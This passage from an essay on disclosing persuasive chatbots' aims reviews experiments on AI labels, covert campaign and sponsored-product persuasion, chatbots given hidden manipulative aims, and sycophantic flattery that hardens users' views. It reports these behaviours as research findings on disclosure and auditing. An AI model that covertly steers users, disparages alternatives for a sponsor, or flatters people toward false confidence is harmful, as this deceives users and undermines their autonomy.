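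People noticed the label, since 98 percent of those who saw it remembered it, but they already knew they were talking with an AI chatbot. Between 98 and 99 percent of participants in every group, including those who had seen no notice, said afterwards that they had talked with one. Almost 30 percent of the people who had seen no notice falsely remembered an AI label.

That explains this experiment, but labels have also failed when they gave people new information. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. Of the readers who saw no attribution, only 31 percent thought an AI had written it,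 and 39 percent thought a person had. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The label made no significant difference overall, but older readers responded less to a message labelled as AI than to one labelled as human.

The results were similar in a conversation. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and expert groups. In the expert group, 45 percent later wrote about their partner in a way that showed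 they thought it was human, while 21 percent suspected an AI.

Readers can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it, which may be why the label had so little effect in these studies. In Luo and colleagues' study, loan customers bought far less once they knew that a machine was calling, but they had to decide whether to trust the caller with their money.

Whether people think they are talking with a machine can affect how much its arguments persuade them. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, repeated the debunking experiment with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. People's confidence in the theories fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking with an AI, and by about 13 when they thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People saw the supposed human as more neutral.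 The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have exaggerated the difference by removing the most suspicious members of that group. But they also offer plausible reasons for a real difference. People may care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and they may have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment.

### What people did once they knew the aim

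Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the effect of disclosing a chatbot's purpose with *persuasion knowledge*, a term from consumer research for what people know about how others try to influence them. Someone who recognises a persuasion attempt can treat the message as part of a campaign instead of as neutral advice. A notice should therefore have the most effect when it reveals an aim people didn't already know.

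The participants' answers fit this account. Those who had read the chatbot's purpose rated their awareness that it was trying to persuade them 0.71 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than those who had seen only the label. They also reported arguing back more in their heads. In the chats, 15.5 percent of them used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice as many as in either of the other groups. They did not get noticeably angrier, and they stayed in the conversation slightly longer. However, the researchers asked these questions after the second rating of the policy, so they can't be sure that greater awareness caused the smaller shift.

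The campaign's reputation suffered too. People who knew the purpose rated its methods about a third of a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale, though their average rating was still slightly above the midpoint. Their support for stronger penalties against the campaign was higher by a similar amount. The AI label alone did not harm the campaign's reputation in these ways.

This reaction may have been partly to the secrecy. The card disclosed the purpose, the method and the order to conceal the purpose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge. A campaign that meant to be honest would not give that order, so its notice would sound much less like an exposé, and the campaign might lose less influence than this one did.

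The researchers also chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, and used only one model with one style of argument. Participants had to stay for at least two rounds, whereas people can ignore such a message from a real campaign. People who see the same notice every week may also stop reading it.

### Three other warnings

A chatbot that promotes products also has a purpose to disclose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time.

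| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine that put them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that put them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade readers | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade readers without their noticing | 40.7% |

The warning and labels lowered the chatbot's success by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the disclosure may have helped readers somewhat. The tests of the last two versions ran two weeks after the others, so the comparison isn't strictly randomised. Still, more than half of the readers chose a sponsored book after being told that the chatbot would promote some books.

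One reason may be that the labels did not alert readers to bias in how the chatbot described the other books. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbot was most likely to succeed when it made the unsponsored books less appealing, by adding caveats or describing them flatly. A reader who is suspicious of praise for a "Sponsored" book may still believe a lukewarm remark about an unlabelled one. She may also not mind the promotion, since she came for a recommendation and a promoted novel can still be enjoyable.

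Hiding the attempt at persuasion reduced the shop's influence more than disclosing it did. A chatbot that has to avoid notice can't praise one book lavishly and dismiss the rest, so its success fell by about 20 points. If the shop had to choose between a subtle chatbot and a disclosure label, it would sell more sponsored books with the label. But it would sell the most with an enthusiastic chatbot and no label, so it might not disclose anything unless a rule required it.

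Much more detailed disclosure worked better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. After the chatbot's third reply, half of the participants received a warning and began to see a tag under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could click the tag to highlight the suspect phrase and read about the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without these notices and 3.3 points with them.

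The notices appropriately lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions. Agreement that it had good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of its capability fell less. But only 4.6 percent of the messages from people who saw the notices questioned its motives, while 28.4 percent disputed what it had said and about 40 percent simply carried on with the conversation. Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would do better to leave.

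The chatbot in that experiment recorded its tactic and aim before it wrote each reply, and the notices drew on that record. Smith and colleagues first tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately on the tactics in 100 replies, and a language model's judgements hardly matched theirs. So for now this kind of protection depends on the deployer revealing the chatbot's plan, either willingly or because the law requires it.

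Warnings about flattery have been less effective. Cheng (2026) found that AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human respondents did. In Cheng's experiments, people who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. Knowing that the reply came from an AI did not protect them, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

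In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warning banners on 2,610 people who discussed a quarrel of their own with a flattering chatbot. One banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. Another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The AI notice alone had no measurable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, but did not significantly change how right they felt or whether they meant to repair the relationship.

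The warnings' effects on opinions of the chatbot and on its influence differed less than the paper's title suggests. The stronger warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09, which was not. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and the confidence intervals for people's sense of being right extended beyond it for both stronger warnings. Unlike the equivalence test for the campaign's AI label, this result does not rule out a small but useful effect.

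A general warning about flattery also does little to help people. Someone who knows that a chatbot "may" agree with her when she is wrong still doesn't know whether she is wrong this time, and she would probably like to think she isn't. The campaign's card, by contrast, named the exact opinion the chatbot was promoting. PPC Land describes a simulation by an MIT-led team in which even perfectly rational users who knew about the flattery could become confident in false beliefs.

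### Borrowing from the rules for political advertisements

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that lawmakers could model a duty to disclose a chatbot's purpose on the EU's political advertising regulation, Regulation 2024/900. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but its requirements can be adapted to them fairly easily.

| What a political advertisement must disclose | What a campaign's chatbot could disclose |
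|---|---|
| That it is a political advertisement | That the campaign has set it to change the user's opinion, and on what |
| Who sponsors it | Which organisation runs the campaign |
| If it uses personal data for targeting, the main criteria and the reasoning behind them | Why it contacted this person, and which facts about her it uses to choose its arguments |

The experiment tested only the first of these. Its card didn't name the campaign or explain how it had chosen whom to contact, but it did include the chatbot's instructions, which the regulation doesn't require. An advertisement's sponsor has less need to publish instructions, because everyone can read the finished advertisement. A chatbot writes something different for each person, so nobody can check in advance everything it will say, and its instructions are the closest substitute. Few people would read a page of them before every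 chat, so a practical version might state the aim in one sentence and link to the full text.

A deployer could lie by announcing that its chatbot "helps you explore the issue" while instructing it to argue for one side. People would be worse off than with no notice, because they would lower their guard. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that purpose disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor can compare the notice with the chatbot's instructions, which exist as a file, whereas a human canvasser's orders may never have been written down.

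But the file may not contain the aim. Smith and colleagues point out that a model can also steer people because of how its developer trained it, without any instruction. An auditor would then have to look at what the chatbot does. To check a shop's chatbot, she could have test customers make identical requests and count how often it recommends the products that earn the shop the most.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which chatbots the duty should cover. Users don't need a notice that a shop's chatbot is there to sell them something, and such notices would add to the banner blindness that the European Commission warns of. The duty would do the most good where the aim is hard to guess, as when a campaign pays for a chatbot's friendly discussion of housing policy or a publisher pays for its book recommendation.

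### Is lost influence a cost?

If disclosure halves how far each conversation moves people, a campaign needs twice as many conversations to produce the same total change in opinion. That may be affordable, because chatbot conversations are cheap, but the damage to the campaign's reputation could be harder to repair.

For the person talking to the chatbot, this loss of influence looks like the purpose of the disclosure rule. If a chatbot moves her 12.6 points when she doesn't know its goal and 6.3 when she does, about half of its influence depends on her not knowing. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, using automated fact-checking, classified 95.7 percent of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so one could object that disclosure made people resist true information.

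They had good reason to. Suppose that ten facts bear on whether a policy is good. If it is good, eight of them favour it, and if it is bad, three do. You start out thinking the policy is as likely to be good as bad. A neutral source picks three facts at random, and all three favour the policy. That would happen 47 percent of the time with a good policy and less than 1 percent of the time with a bad one, so you can now be 98 percent sure that the policy is good. A campaign's chatbot, however, looks for three favourable facts and finds them whether the policy is good or bad, so the same three true facts should leave you at 50 percent.

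Some true facts matter more than others, and listeners can judge some of them for themselves, so an advocate's arguments should usually have some influence. The 6.3-point effect that remained after disclosure may reflect this. The experiment doesn't show whether halving the chatbot's influence was too much correction, too little or the right amount. But people can't correct for one-sidedness at all if they think an advocate is neutral.

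The objection is stronger when the chatbot's aim serves the user. Even then, disclosure sometimes has no downside. A gambler who sets up a chatbot to talk her out of betting already knows what it is trying to do and wants it to succeed. The same goes for a booking agent, since the restaurant wants to fill the table.

Debunking is harder, because the user hasn't asked anyone to change her mind. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that people who had heard that a chatbot was politically slanted found it less persuasive when it challenged their misconceptions, and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. If purpose disclosure halved the effect in Boissin and colleagues' experiment too, confidence in conspiracy theories would fall by 5 points instead of 10, and some people would keep false beliefs they might otherwise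 have given up.

A health ministry that kept quiet about its chatbot's aim for that reason would be relying on an exception for benevolent aims. Nearly any deployer could claim the same exception, because nearly every deployer believes that its aim is good for people, including the lender with a loan to sell. Secrecy is also especially risky with this audience. If someone already suspects the authorities of secretly manipulating the public, discovering that a ministry had set up its chatbot to change her mind without telling her would give her real evidence for her theory. The ministry could instead have the chatbot begin by saying that it will argue against the theory and inviting her to check every source. None of these experiments tested that opening, so it is unclear how much of the 10-point effect would remain.
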